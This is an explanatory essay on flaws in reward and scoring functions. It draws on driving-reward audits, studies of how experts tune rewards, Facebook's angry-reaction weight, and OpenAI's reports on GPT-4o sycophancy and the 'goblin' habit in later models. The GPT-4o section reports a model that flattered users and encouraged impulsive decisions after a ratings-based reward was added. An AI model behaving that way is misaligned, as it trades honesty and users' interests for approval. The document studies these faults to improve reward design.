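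All four rewards in the table rank a completed trip highest, so these findings don't mean that the trained cars preferred to crash. As with the delivery robot, the wrong order matters when an agent can't finish safely.

### How safely the rewards require a car to drive

Only two rewards passed the second check, and both failed the third. For the intersection reward, the indifference point is 83 per cent. That may sound fairly strict, but each trip is only about 20 metres long. Knox and colleagues therefore converted the indifference points into distances:

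distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. At the intersection, this comes to one collision every 110 metres.

The intersection reward also shows how an ending rule can change the acceptable risk. It subtracts 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, so a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1. The same paper used a 60-second limit for intersections with a blocked view, where a car that waits it out loses 3. If nothing else changes, the indifference point there falls to 65 per cent, or one collision every 47 metres, so the car may take more risks where it can see less.

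The most cautious of the nine rewards, by Cai and colleagues (2019), was for driving through crowds. Its penalty rises with the square of the car's speed at impact, and its indifference point is 96 per cent. Over trips of 40 metres, that allows about one collision per kilometre. In the later version of the audit, Knox and colleagues put this at 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They estimated the drunk drivers' rate roughly, by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37, but even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, all nine rewards would still allow a higher collision rate.

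### The objection to heavy crash penalties

A designer could argue that these lenient penalties keep the car learning, since a heavy penalty can make idling the better choice before the car has learned to drive, as with the delivery robot. This argument has some force, because the roundabout penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 10 million for the reward to require 1,000 kilometres between collisions.

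Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty that suits learning depends on how well the agent currently drives, while the penalty that defines the task should not. A designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The small early weights then act like a shaping term that fades out during training.

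Raising the crash penalty too early can make idling more rewarding than delivering. With a time penalty of 0.1, a delivery robot that succeeds on 90 per cent of its trips earns more reward by idling once the crash penalty passes 183. A designer aiming for 1,911, the penalty that requires a 99 per cent success rate, therefore has to keep it below 183 until the robot succeeds on more than 90 per cent of its trips. Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule. They leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the first three checks.

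They also suggest choosing the final value by expressing every term in money. Some prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars, a figure used to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. A collision weight based on such a price has a justification outside the training run, so a designer has less excuse to lower it when the agent learns slowly.

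*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but argues that the eight checks are hard to apply by hand. Nobody can list every undesirable behaviour that a reward might encourage in real traffic, so the review proposes starting with programs that generate dangerous scenarios automatically. The objection applies mainly to the search for loopholes. Comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked takes a few lines of arithmetic, and most of the rewards failed that check.

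### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, and then changed the weights or terms until the agent behaved well enough. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why they found no obvious loopholes. A designer would have noticed a car driving in circles and edited the reward. But if the trained agent usually completes its trips, its behavior doesn't show the designer that the reward ranks a crash above staying parked.

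The finished rewards don't show when a fault was introduced. The collision weight on the roundabout may have been 10 from the first draft, or somebody may have cut it from 1,000 to get the car moving. The audit therefore measures how common certain faults were in published research up to 2020, but not how often repairs caused them.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people tune reward functions. They surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people design a reward for a small task in one-hour sessions. All 30 had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students.

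The task is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise reproduces the score exactly, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants added shaping.

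Booth and colleagues called a reward valid if the best policy under it scored as well as the best policy under the true reward. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the submitted rewards were valid. Only 47 per cent were valid when the corners were opposite, so 53 per cent of the experts had written a reward that did not work for every layout. One such reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. The agent still got more reward by eating when the walk to the food was short, but when the walk was long it got more by staying at the water and going hungry. The test compares only the best policies, so at least as many rewards would have failed if they had been required to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

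The cause was usually that participants confused rewards with returns. Most (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers in that order. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to keep drinking forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step, about 60 per episode, and going for food would expose it to the −1. The participant meant the 0.3 as a grade, but it works as a living reward. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned rewards adding up.

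### Rewards that suit one training setup

Booth and colleagues also asked whether experts fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm. On average, each participant tried about four rewards before submitting one. The researchers retrained agents on all of them with three standard algorithms at fixed settings. They counted a submission as overfitted if an earlier reward clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. In the most extreme case, a discarded reward scored 138,092 with one algorithm and the submitted reward scored 1,031.

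This measure makes the hypothesis fairly easy to support. With several rewards and three algorithms, an earlier reward has many chances to come out ahead, and the threshold for a clear win was only 2 per cent of the highest possible score. The researchers also disregarded each participant's own algorithm and settings, so the 68 per cent figure doesn't directly show that the submitted reward did well in the setup its designer had tuned it for.

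A larger experiment without human participants supports the general point. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate and between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor. For 107 rewards that participants had written, it was between −0.08 and 0.25 when they changed the algorithm.

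These figures mix two effects, because a new discount factor can change the task as well as the learning, while a new learning rate affects only the learning. The order changed about as much in both cases, which suggests that a good training run is weak evidence that a reward is good, since much of the result depends on the setup.

These findings all come from one small grid, and an hour is a short time to design a reward. Designers of real systems have longer, but they must choose many more than four numbers and usually have no true score to check against. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. Knox gives similar advice and adds that designers should plot the true return and the return with shaping during training. If the return with shaping rises while the true return falls, the shaping has begun to change the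 task.

### The angry reaction on Facebook

Facebook's news feed is a deployed system whose weights are known. Its formula scores posts to rank them for each user and is not a reward for training a reinforcement-learning agent. But it is a weighted sum, and Facebook repeatedly edited one of its weights.

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* traces Facebook's formula to late 2017, when people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Facebook responded with a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for each kind of response to a post. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", counted five times as much as a like. A member of staff warned at the time that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, The Week's summary of Washington Post reporting. Facebook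 cut the weight of the angry reaction to four times that of a like in 2018 and later to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists reactions as worth 0 to 2 points as of September 2020.

Suppose one post gets 100 likes and another gets 24 angry reactions. If each angry reaction has a weight of 5, the angry post leads 120 to 100. With a weight of 4, it trails 96 to 100, and with a weight of 0 it scores nothing. Cutting the weight from 5 to 4 changes the order only of posts whose scores were already close, while cutting it to 0 removes angry reactions from the score.

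*How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook's own research found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and that lowering the weight limited their spread. Reason (2021) objects that "love" had the same raised weight and that people used it far more than "angry". This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, since the higher weight also promoted posts that people loved, but it doesn't address the finding about which posts the angry reaction promoted.

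The effect of this weight is harder to isolate because the 2017 formula also changed several others. A hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2021) includes press reports on internal memos in which Facebook's data scientists described "unhealthy side effects" for political and news content. The data scientists mainly blamed the heavy weight on reshared posts. The record also includes a complaint from European political parties that the formula had led them to shift their policy positions. People who wanted an audience adapted to the score much as an agent in training adapts to a reward.

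### User ratings in ChatGPT's reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

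In the company's early assessment, these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new term probably pushed the model further toward sycophancy. Adding a term reduces the existing terms' share of the total reward, even if their weights stay the same.

OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Such changes can still cause a problem when combined. Suppose the reward scores a frank answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and three edits each reduce that lead by 0.25. The frank answer still leads after any one or two edits, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.15. Testing each edit separately would miss this reversal, so the designer has to compare the answers again under the combined reward.

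OpenAI did test the combined model, but the tests missed the fault for different reasons:

- The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so it was poorly placed to reveal that the model had learned to please.
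- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The designers therefore knew which comparison they wanted to keep, but had no test for it at release.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to the impressions of expert testers. These measures are aimed more at detecting sycophancy than at changing the reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI did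 not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

The account is first-hand, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part, and it gives no weights and no results from a model trained without the new term. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

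### A reward for playfulness and a rise in goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less serious fault to a single reward term. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. These mentions became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for the cause.

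The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Its designers had meant to encourage a playful style and had not noticed that the reward favoured one way of being playful.

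The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be Nerdy, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Models had written some of these examples, so a habit encouraged by one reward could pass to a later model through the data. A designer who adds a term for one setting therefore has to check comparisons outside that setting too.

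The term's effects continued for a time after it was removed. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, deleted the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

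This is stronger evidence about one reward term than the sycophancy report provides, because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and found which reward gave higher scores to those with the creatures. It still falls short of an experiment, since OpenAI does not describe training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, and it removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time.

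The investigation was also unusually easy in one respect, because a program can count mentions of goblins. If a reward term had made the model slightly more willing to accept a user's mistaken claim, no single word would have revealed the change. User feedback helped to expose both of OpenAI's faults, and companies choose which investigations to publish. Such reports can therefore establish that an added term sometimes changes behaviour nobody meant to change, but not how often, because nobody counts harmless edits or unnoticed harm.
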